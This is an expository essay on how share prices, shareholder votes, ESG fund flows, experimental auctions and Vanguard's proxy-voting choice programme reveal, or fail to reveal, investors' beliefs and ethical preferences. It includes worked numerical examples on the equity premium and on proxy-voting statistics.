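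A simplified version with invented numbers shows the main effect. A thousand investors own one share each and can buy one more. Their attitudes to a proposed clean technology are spread evenly from −10 to +10. Each investor values a share at $100 plus her attitude if the company adopts the technology, and at $100 minus her attitude if it doesn't.

If everyone expects adoption, the 500 investors with positive attitudes buy out the others and vote for the technology. If everyone expects rejection, the 500 with negative attitudes buy the shares and vote against it. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. The price is $100 in both cases because that is a share's value to an investor with an attitude of zero, who is indifferent between buying and selling. An observer could not infer what the original thousand investors wanted from either the vote or the price.

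In the full model, the price depends on this marginal investor, the decision depends on the median voter, and shareholder welfare depends on the average investor who holds shares after trading. These three can have different preferences. If the median voter favours a proposal less than the average holder does but more than the marginal investor does, lowering the majority needed to pass it makes shareholders better off on average but reduces the share price. Levit and colleagues conclude that a price rise after a vote is not reliable evidence that the vote benefited shareholders. Easier trading can also make shareholders worse off, because it lets investors with extreme views gather more of the votes.

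### The representative investor and the equity premium

Prices may still contain information about how investors weigh risk and time, which economists usually extract by assuming a representative investor. Let pₜ be the price of a share in year t, yₜ its dividend, cₜ the investor's consumption and U′(c) the value to her of a little extra consumption. She is content with her holdings when

pₜ U′(cₜ) = γ E[ (pₜ₊₁ + yₜ₊₁) U′(cₜ₊₁) ]

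The left side is what she gives up by buying one more share. The right side is what she expects to gain by collecting the dividend and selling the share a year later, multiplied by the discount factor γ.

Shares tend to pay well when times are good and an extra dollar matters less. Investors therefore need a higher average return to hold them than to hold safe government debt. The difference is called the equity premium, and its size should show how much investors dislike risk.

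Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, tested this with American data from 1889 to 1978, adjusted for inflation.

| Annual figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average return on shares | 6.98% |
| Average return on relatively safe short-term debt | 0.80% |
| Average growth in consumption per person | 1.83% |
| Standard deviation of consumption growth | 3.57% |

They assumed that U′(c) = c^(−α), where α is relative risk aversion. If α is 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. Mehra (2003), in *The Equity Premium*, gives a simple formula for the case where dividends and consumption grow in step, at rates that are lognormal and independent from year to year:

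ln(average return on shares) − ln(safe return) = α × variance of the logarithm of consumption growth

Here a return of 6.98% counts as 1.0698. The left side is ln 1.0698 − ln 1.008, or about 0.0595. The variance is about 0.00125, so

α = 0.0595 / 0.00125 ≈ 47.6

According to Mehra, most studies find a value of α close to 2. The earlier estimates that Mehra and Prescott list, from evidence such as people's portfolios, their savings over a lifetime and the behaviour of farmers, run from near zero to about 2. They concede that each of these studies is open to challenge, but a value near 50 is hard to believe. A person with α = 2 would give up an even chance of living on $50,000 or $100,000 a year for as little as about $66,700 a year for certain, while a person with α = 47.6 would accept about $50,750.

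Mehra and Prescott allowed α to be as high as 10 and required the safe return to be between 0% and 4%. The largest premium their model could then produce was 0.35 percentage points, compared with the actual 6.18. A high α also distorts the safe return. In Mehra's version of the model, setting α to 10 and γ to 0.99 gives a safe return of 12.7%, because people who expect to be richer next year would rather spend now than save. At α = 47.6, fear of a bad year outweighs this, and people are so eager to save that the same γ would give a safe return of about −44%. Raising the return to about zero requires a γ of about 0.55, which means that utility next year counts for little more than half as much as utility now. If γ stayed at that level, raising α to 50 would push the safe return from about zero to −10%.

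The figure of 47.6 is imprecise. The standard error of the average premium is 1.76 percentage points, and a premium two standard errors lower would imply an α of about 21. The formula also assumes that share returns are no more volatile than consumption, but their standard deviation was 16.54%. With that figure, α would be about 11 if returns and consumption were perfectly correlated. A weaker correlation requires a higher α, about 27 at a correlation of 0.4. All these values are well above 2.

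### Beliefs and preferences in the same price

Fear of a disaster could explain the premium without extreme risk aversion. Suppose investors have α = 4 and γ = 0.94. They expect consumption to grow by 2% in most years, but think it has a 2% chance each year of falling by 40%. The pricing equation then gives a safe return of about 0.4% and a premium of about 5.5 percentage points, close to the historical figures. No such fall occurred in the 90 years of data, but if the investors were right about the odds, there was a 16% chance of seeing none in that time.

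A later review by Mehra covers the disaster explanation and many others. In some of these, people get used to a standard of living and mind even small falls below it. Others involve taxes, or limits on borrowing that keep people from buying shares. The premium could therefore come from what investors want, what they believe or what they are able to do.

Prices alone don't separate beliefs from preferences, because the pricing equation multiplies the probability of each outcome by the value of an extra dollar in that outcome. Suppose the economy is in a boom, γ is 0.9, and a promise of $1 payable only if there is a slump next year costs 27 cents. Investors may think a slump has a 20% chance and value a dollar 1.5 times as much in a slump as in a boom, since 0.9 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.27. Or they may give a slump a 30% chance and value a dollar equally in a slump and a boom, since 0.9 × 0.3 × 1 =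 0.27. The same problem arose with the woman who avoided the bakery because of imagined fumes.

In 2015 Stephen Ross published a "recovery theorem" that appeared to solve it. Ross assumed that the value of an extra dollar depends only on the current state of the economy, and that the observer knows the price of each promise starting from every state. For example:

| State now | Price of $1 payable in a boom next year | Price of $1 payable in a slump next year |
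|---|---|---|
| Boom | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Slump | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Let k be the value of a dollar in a slump relative to a boom. Dividing each price by the relative value of the dollar leaves γ times a probability. The probabilities from each starting state add up to one, so

0.72 + 0.27/k = γ and 0.30k + 0.45 = γ

The only positive solution is k = 1.5, with γ = 0.9. The chance of a slump after a boom is then 0.27 / (0.9 × 1.5), or 20%. Ross proved that exactly one such solution exists for any finite number of states, as long as the economy can eventually get from each state to every other.

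Jaroslav Borovička, Lars Peter Hansen and José Scheinkman replied in 2016 that the assumption about the value of a dollar excludes lasting changes. Suppose each slump permanently lowers consumption, and so permanently multiplies the value of a dollar by 1.5. If slumps have a 20% chance every year and γ is 0.9, the two prices are 0.72 (no slump) and 0.27 (slump), whatever the current state. Ross's equations then give k = 1, γ = 0.99 and a 27% chance of a slump. The observer would conclude that investors are pessimistic and don't mind risk, although their beliefs are accurate and they dislike risk a good deal.

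This is a serious objection, because economies don't reliably return to their old path after a slump. In the simplified model that gave an α of 47.6, all changes in consumption are permanent, and Ross's method would find no risk aversion.

### Which investors move prices

Modelling investors as one representative investor also obscures whose trades set the price. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in 2021 that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the total value of the stock market by about $5. They attribute this largely to funds that keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares and so hardly respond to prices. Koijen, Robert Richmond and Motohiro Yogo found that, per dollar managed, hedge funds and small active managers influence share prices more than pension funds and insurers do. If these findings are right, a price may depend more on a fund's rules or a manager's strategy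 than on the wishes of the people whose money it is.

It is less clear how much investors with social aims affect prices. In *Socially-Minded Investors and Corporate Behavior*, Fox and Patel (2026) expect some effect when investors hold only companies whose conduct they approve of. They find mixed evidence on whether the effect is large enough to make managers change the excluded companies' conduct.

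A last example shows why even a clear effect on prices would be hard to interpret. Dana has $9 million and Eli has $1 million. Both expect a share in an oil company to pay $100, but Eli would give up $20 a share to avoid owning part of a polluter. Suppose each buys shares in proportion to their wealth and to the gap between their own valuation and the price. The price is then the wealth-weighted average of their valuations, minus a discount for risk. If the discount is $30, the price is

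0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 − 30 = $68

Without Eli's objection it would be $70. An observer who sees $68 could explain it in at least four ways:

| Explanation | Expected payment | Average dislike of pollution | Discount for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli objects strongly and Dana does not | $100 | $2 | $30 |
| Both object slightly | $100 | $2 | $30 |
| Neither objects, but both expect less | $98 | $0 | $30 |
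| Neither objects, but both fear risk more | $100 | $0 | $32 |

Dana and Eli each trade until one more share is worth exactly $68 to them, after allowing for the risk they already bear. The price therefore reflects their trade-offs at the margin, weighted by wealth. The average dislike of $2 matches neither Dana's nor Eli's, and people who suffer from the pollution but own no investments have no weight. If Dana and Eli exchanged fortunes, the price would fall to $52 even though their preferences stayed the same.

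## What votes, fund choices and experiments show about investors' values

A share price reflects both what investors want and what they expect a company to earn. An experimenter can separate the two by telling people what a share will pay and how much good or harm the company will do. In *The moral preferences of investors*, Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues (2025) did this by auctioning shares in invented companies for real money.

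### An auction of good and bad companies

Each participant in the online experiment started with $2 to spend, and a separate fund held $1 for a charity they had picked from a list of six. Participants then bid for shares in three companies. A neutral company paid its whole profit, between 50 cents and $1, to the shareholder. An ethical company gave 10 to 50 cents of its profit to the charity and paid the shareholder the rest. An unethical company paid the shareholder its whole profit plus 10 to 50 cents that it took from the charity's fund.

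After each bid, a computer drew a random price between $0 and $2, and the bidder bought the share at that price if the bid was higher. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the share is worth to them. Someone who values a share at 80 cents but bids 60 cents may miss the chance to buy it for 70 cents, and if they bid $1, they may have to pay 90 cents. The researchers admitted only the 832 people, out of 1,047, who got full marks on a practice quiz.

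The experiment had two main versions. In one, the charity gained or lost the money whether or not the participant bought the share. In the other, this happened only if the participant bought it. Suppose a company pays a dividend s and gives c to the charity. Owning the share is worth s + αc to the participant, and seeing the charity get the money without owning the share is worth βc. Her best bid is then

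- s + (α − β)c if the charity gets the money anyway
- s + αc if the charity gets it only when she buys.

Someone who cares only about how much the charity receives has α = β, so she bids nothing extra in the first version, while someone who cares only about owning good companies has β = 0, so she bids the same in both versions. The table shows how much actual bids rose.

| For each extra dollar of | Charity gets the money anyway | Charity gets it only if the participant buys |
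|---|---|---|
| Dividend | 61 cents | 65 cents |
| Money for the charity | 37 cents | 55 cents |

A fully attentive bidder would bid a dollar more for each extra dollar of dividend. Participants bid only 61 cents more, so Bonnefon and colleagues divide the 37 cents by 0.61 and conclude that owners valued a dollar for the charity about as much as 61 cents for themselves.

People bid about 15 cents more for a company that gave 40 cents to the charity, even when their bid could not affect the gift. Any extra they paid went to the experimenter. Most of them could have kept that money and donated it directly at the end, but only 24% of those with this option gave anything. The companies' generosity had no detectable effect on these donations. This behaviour fits a wish to own good companies much better than a wish to cause good.

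It is less clear whether people also wanted to cause some good. Bonnefon and colleagues report no evidence that they did, because the difference between 37 and 55 cents could be due to chance (p = 0.13). But the experiment was too small to rule it out, as the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +41 cents. Taken at face value, the figures give α = 0.55/0.65, or 0.85, and β = 0.24, so caring about the effect would account for more than a quarter of what people were willing to pay. A separate group of 245 people, who played for stakes five times as high, added 30 cents in the first version and 56 in the second. The average of the two differences, weighted by precision, is about 20 cents, which is borderline significant by conventional standards.

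The results also count against Hart and Zingales's assumption that shareholders mind harm only when they feel responsible for it. Participants in the auction bid 46 cents less for each dollar that a company took from the charity, even though they could not prevent this. That supports the rival models, in which concern about harm lowers share prices.

The sums were small, though, and a person who pays 15 cents for moral reasons may not pay $15,000. Fewer than a third of the participants from the first recruitment site owned shares. The researchers tried to recruit share traders from a second site, but only about 60% of those recruits said in the survey that they traded shares.

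### Other experiments

When Florian Heeb and colleagues offered experienced investors a choice of funds, the investors would pay more for a sustainable fund, but not significantly more for one that prevented more carbon emissions. In the auction, by contrast, doubling the gift roughly doubled its effect on bids. This may be because the auction let people compare options, and few people know whether half a tonne of carbon dioxide is a lot without a comparison. Everyone in the auction bid on three companies in turn, and Heeb's investors did respond to differences in impact when they compared several sustainable funds.

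Jacquelyn Humphrey and colleagues found that people invested less than usual in assets that took money from charities, but no more than usual in assets that gave money to them. In the auction, bids fell by 46 cents for each dollar taken and rose by 28 cents for each dollar given, which is only weak evidence of the same asymmetry (p = 0.08). People in Humphrey's experiment had to learn what each asset paid as they invested, so their beliefs about the payoffs may have affected the result.

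In a third experiment, by Daniel Brodback and colleagues, investors paid less for ethical behaviour when the company was performing poorly. If this is typical, no single number describes how much an investor cares about ethics, and investors will appear more generous in a study done during a boom than in one done during a slump.

### Money flows between funds

Real investors have far more at stake when they choose a fund. In March 2016 the research firm Morningstar began rating funds' sustainability from one to five globes, based on the shares they held. Samuel Hartzmark and Abigail Sussman reported in 2019 that, on balance, investors withdrew more than $12 billion from the lowest-rated funds and put more than $24 billion into the highest-rated ones. Because the ratings changed what investors could easily see without changing what the funds owned, this is good evidence that investors responded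 to the label.

However, the label may have changed what investors expected to earn. In an accompanying experiment, people expected funds with more globes to perform better, although Hartzmark and Sussman found no sign that these funds did. The size of the flows therefore does not show how much investors valued sustainability for its own sake.

Suppose sustainability is worth v percentage points of return a year to an investor, and she moves her savings to a five-globe fund. If she expects the new fund to earn half a point more than the old one, her move shows only that v is greater than −0.5, so she may not care about sustainability at all. If she expects it to earn a point less, v must be greater than 1.

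Arno Riedl and Paul Smeets matched the investment records of Dutch fund clients with a survey that asked about expected returns, and with a game in which one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to give back. Clients who gave back more were more likely to hold socially responsible funds. Holders of these funds expected lower returns from them and paid higher fees, so they seem to have knowingly given up some money. The study also found that a wish to impress other people influenced the choice of these funds.

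In 2023 Stefano Giglio and colleagues published a survey of the fund company Vanguard's American clients about ESG investing, which takes account of companies' environmental and social conduct and their governance. On average, the clients expected ESG investments to earn 1.4 percentage points a year less than the market over ten years. If the market returned 7% a year, a $10,000 ESG investment would then be worth about $2,400 less than a market investment after ten years.

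| Main reason for investing in ESG funds | Share of clients |
|---|---|
| No reason to | 45% |
| Ethics | 25% |
| Protection against climate risks | 22% |
| Higher returns | 7% |

Clients who gave ethical reasons held the most ESG investments, but even among them, only those who expected ESG investments to beat the market held a meaningful amount. These clients apparently cared about ethics but not enough to accept a lower return, which is hard to reconcile with the Dutch results. Some people may also buy for ethical reasons and then persuade themselves that the investment will do well, in which case their optimism results from their values and is not a separate cause of the purchase.

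### Inferring values from votes

Shareholders vote at annual meetings on directors, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders. Patrick Bolton and colleagues used these votes to place large investors on a line, much as political scientists do with members of a parliament. The method assumes that each proposal has two positions on the line, one if it passes and one if it fails, and that an investor usually votes for the closer one. If one fund supports both emissions targets and limits on pay, a second supports only the limits and a third supports neither, the second is placed between the other two.

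Bolton and colleagues found that a group of investors, including public pension funds, consistently voted in a more socially and environmentally friendly direction. These voting patterns show which investors vote alike, but not why. A pension fund may vote for emissions targets because it cares about the climate or because it expects a carbon tax to hurt profits.

Michele Fioretti, Victor Saint-Jean and Simon Smith used media coverage of annual meetings to infer what different kinds of shareholders want. Shareholders the public can identify backed spending on good works, which lowered profits by 1 to 3%, while large financial shareholders opposed it. This shows that disagreement among shareholders can affect what a company does.

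A shareholder who backs good works when reporters are watching may mainly want the credit. She also pays only part of the cost. If a company earns $100 million and good works lower that by 2%, a founder with 5% of the shares loses $100,000 and the other owners lose $1.9 million. The founder's support implies only that the good works are worth at least $100,000 to her, even though they cost $2 million in total.

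### Which proposals reach a vote

Shareholders can vote only on the proposals on the ballot. *US Proxy-Voting Trends* reports that average support for environmental and social proposals at large and mid-sized American companies fell from 18.8% in 2023 to 11.6% in 2025, while support for governance proposals stayed at around 30%. The fall may mean that shareholders care less about environmental and social issues, or that the proposals became more demanding.

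In November 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) largely stopped ruling on whether companies could leave shareholder proposals off the ballot. By some estimates in *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends*, shareholders then submitted 40–50% fewer proposals than in 2025. *Governance Proposals Dominate the 2026 Proxy Season* suggests the fall may reflect a change of strategy by the people who write proposals, some of whom turned to governance questions that more shareholders support.

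Average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9% in 2026, according to Broadridge, a company that processes shareholder votes (Randall, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, 2026). But the mix of proposals had changed, with 47% fewer environmental and social proposals reaching a vote, according to EconoTimes (*Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data*, 2026).

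When fewer environmental and social proposals come to a vote, average support across all proposals can rise even if no shareholder changes their mind. Suppose shareholders vote on 100 governance proposals with 30% support and 100 environmental and social ones with 11.6%, for an average of 20.8%. If the number of environmental and social proposals falls to 53 and support for each kind stays the same, the average rises to 23.6%.

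### How far fund managers speak for their clients

When people own shares through a fund, the fund's manager usually votes for them, which is known as proxy voting. In 2025 the percentage of votes that managers cast in favour of directors ranged from 87.6% at Dimensional to 99.3% at Capital Group, according to *Say-on-Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers*. The two firms' clients may differ, but different voting policies seem a more likely explanation for the gap.

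*US Proxy-Voting Trends* also finds that the ten largest American managers supported shareholder proposals less than the market as a whole did in each of the three years, while the next forty supported them more. Funds sold as sustainable were much more likely to back environmental and social proposals. Choosing such a fund gives at least some indication of what a client wants. But managers also vote on behalf of clients who bought an ordinary index fund because it was cheap, which gives no such indication.

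Vanguard is an extreme case, having supported none of the 241 environmental and social shareholder proposals that it considered at American companies in 2025, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard releases investment stewardship report* (2026). This does not prove indifference to the environment, since a manager may vote against a proposal because it is badly written or the company already does what is proposed. But Vanguard's millions of clients would probably not all have voted the same way on all 241 proposals.

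Large clients can move their money when they disagree with a fund manager. In September 2025 the Dutch pension fund PFZW withdrew €14.5 billion from BlackRock over sustainability concerns. An employee whose workplace pension offers a single index fund cannot do this.

### Letting fund investors choose a voting policy

In 2023 Vanguard began letting investors in some of its funds decide how to vote their part of the fund's shares. Investors pick a policy that decides thousands of votes, rather than voting on each proposal. One policy follows the board's recommendations, another is Vanguard's own, and a third, from the advisory firm Glass Lewis, focuses on ESG risks. In 2025 Vanguard added a "wealth-focused" policy from Egan-Jones, which opposes ESG proposals unless they directly help a company earn revenue, and a "mirror" policy, which copies how other shareholders vote. It also dropped an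 option not to vote.

The next table combines figures from Vanguard (2026) with participation data from the Vanguard (2025) report on the programme. The percentages are shares of participating assets.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass Lewis ESG | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Company board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Egan-Jones wealth-focused | – | – | 23% | 22% |
| Vanguard's own policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
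| Not voting (to 2024) or mirror (from 2025) | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Participating investors | 6,800 | 40,000 | 82,000 | 507,000 |
| Participating assets | $0.6 billion | $2 billion | $9 billion | $151 billion |
| Funds included | 3 | 5 | 8 | 32 |

The money behind the ESG policy grew roughly sixtyfold, from about $0.3 billion (45% of $0.6 billion) to about $18 billion (12% of $151 billion), so its smaller share doesn't by itself show that investors have lost interest in ESG. The percentages depend heavily on which funds are included, how those funds count investors, which options investors are offered and who takes part.

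#### Which funds are included

One of the three original funds was an ESG fund, whose investors chose the ESG policy for 80% of their participating assets in 2025, compared with 11–16% in the other seven funds. Assuming 14% for the other funds, the overall share choosing the ESG policy is 47% when the ESG fund supplies half of the participating assets and 18% when it supplies 6%. Adding non-ESG funds could therefore explain most of the fall in that share from 2023 to 2025, even if nobody's views changed.

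Vanguard gives a similar explanation for the fall from 18% to 12% in 2026, as Segal (2026) reports in *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate*. It points out that support for the ESG policy within the ESG fund rose from 73% in 2023 to 78% in 2026, but support had been slightly higher in 2025, at 80%. Adding more ordinary funds also could not have brought the overall share below 14% if investors in such funds had kept choosing the ESG policy for 14% of their assets. So either the new participants liked the policy less or some of the earlier ones moved away from it.

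Some evidence suggests that the new participants differed from earlier ones. In March 2026 Vanguard made it easier for people who hold its funds through other brokers to take part. Vanguard's figures by age cover only people with Vanguard accounts, and the ESG policy's share was at least 16% in every age group up to 80. If those figures are also shares of assets, the policy's average share among the other participants must have been below 12%.

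#### Counting dollars or people

The percentages are weighted by money invested, although Vanguard's reports sometimes describe them as shares of "investors". An investor with $5 million therefore counts a hundred times as much as one with $50,000. This matters because richer clients choose differently. The table gives the 2025 selections of people who held their funds directly with Vanguard.

| Client's investable assets | Glass Lewis ESG | Egan-Jones wealth-focused |
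|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | 40% | 8% |
| $100,000–$500,000 | 35% | 10% |
| $500,000–$1 million | 30% | 11% |
| $1 million–$5 million | 22% | 17% |
| $5 million or more | 13% | 30% |
| All | 18% | 24% |

No group of clients with less than $5 million chose the wealth-focused policy for more than 17% of its assets. The overall figure was 24%, which implies that clients with at least $5 million held about half or more of the participating assets.

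Suppose 90 investors have $200,000 each and ten have $6 million each, and that, as in the table, 35% of the first group and 13% of the second choose the ESG policy. Then about 33% of the people choose it, but they hold 18% of the assets. The 18% figure is the one to use for predicting how the shares will be voted, because companies count shares, while 33% is the starting point for learning what investors value as people.

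Younger investors and women were also more likely to choose the ESG policy. In 2026, 38.8% of investors under 30 chose it, compared with 16.2% of those aged 62 to 80, and 25% of women chose it, compared with 15% of men. Older people have usually had longer to save, so counting dollars instead of investors gives their views more weight.

#### What the menu offers

The wealth-focused policy took 23% of selections in its first year, leaving a smaller share for the other policies. Vanguard's Dividend Appreciation fund allows a rough test of how the new menu affected the ESG policy, because the fund was in the programme before and after the change. According to Vanguard, the fund's investors chose the ESG policy for 17.9% of their assets in 2024. In 2025 the two new policies took 15% of selections in this fund. If they had drawn from the other policies in proportion to their shares, as the logit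 formula assumes, the ESG share would have fallen to about 15%. It fell to 13%. The new menu could therefore explain about half of the fall even if no investor thought less of the ESG policy, though the number of participants in the programme also doubled that year.

Each policy also bundles many decisions together. The ranges in the next table cover the eight funds between April and June 2025.

| Policy | Shareholder proposals supported | Executive pay approved | Auditors approved |
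|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | 0–1% | 100% | 100% |
| Vanguard's own | 3–13% | 98–100% | 99–100% |
| Egan-Jones wealth-focused | 23–37% | 66–83% | 99–100% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 53–65% | 42–78% | 24–65% |

An investor who picks the ESG policy because she worries about the climate will also vote against a large share of auditors, even if she has no opinion about them. The wealth-focused policy opposes executive pay far more often than Vanguard does, although it sounds like the opposite of the ESG policy. Some people who chose the wealth-focused policy may have wanted to oppose managers, which only the ESG policy let them do until 2025.

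These figures also show roughly how closely Vanguard's own votes matched participants' choices. In the fund that tracks the Russell 1000 index of large American companies, Vanguard's policy supported 8% of shareholder proposals. The average support across policies, weighted by the assets of the investors who chose each one, was about 18%.

#### Who takes part

Vanguard (2026) put the number of eligible investors at 22 million in February 2026, so the 507,000 participants are about 2.3% of them. Yet 83% of investors in a Vanguard survey said it was important for fund managers to consider investors' preferences when voting, and 57% were interested in programmes of this kind. Many people who like the idea may never have heard of the programme, or may think their holding is too small to be worth the trouble.

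The investors who take part may be the ones who feel most strongly. Suppose all investors have equal holdings and 15% favour the ESG policy. If 5% of that group take part, compared with 1.1% of everyone else, overall participation is 1.7%, the actual rate in 2023, and about 45% of participants choose the ESG policy. If taking part later becomes so easy that both groups do it at the same rate, that share falls to 15%.

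We can infer almost nothing about investors as a whole from the selections without an assumption about those who did not take part. Participants hold $151 billion of about $4 trillion in eligible assets, and those who chose the ESG policy hold $18 billion. The policy's true share of support, measured by assets, could be anywhere from 0.5%, if nobody else wanted it, to 97%, if everybody else did. Vanguard votes the remaining shares under its own policy, which investors who never opened the email have not endorsed.

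Some people who appear to have chosen a policy did not choose it themselves. In the nearly 80 participating retirement plans, which together cover more than a million people, the employer or other sponsor picks the policy, and employees who disagree have no separate vote.

Choosing a policy is also free, whereas bidders in the auction paid for their preferences. A client can select the ESG policy knowing that her few shares will almost never decide a vote. Her selection shows which policy she likes best, but not whether she would accept a lower return to see it win.

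Vanguard plans to open the programme to all its American share index funds in 2027, and the rules now make it easier for other managers to hand over votes or give up voting. In December the SEC (2026) published guidance reminding investment advisers that they need not vote their clients' shares, and that they may agree with clients to copy other shareholders or let fund investors decide. Copied votes add no new information. If 60 shares split 36 to 24 and another 40 copy them in the same proportion, the result is 60 to 40 on a full turnout, although 40 of the votes reflect nobody's view of the proposal.
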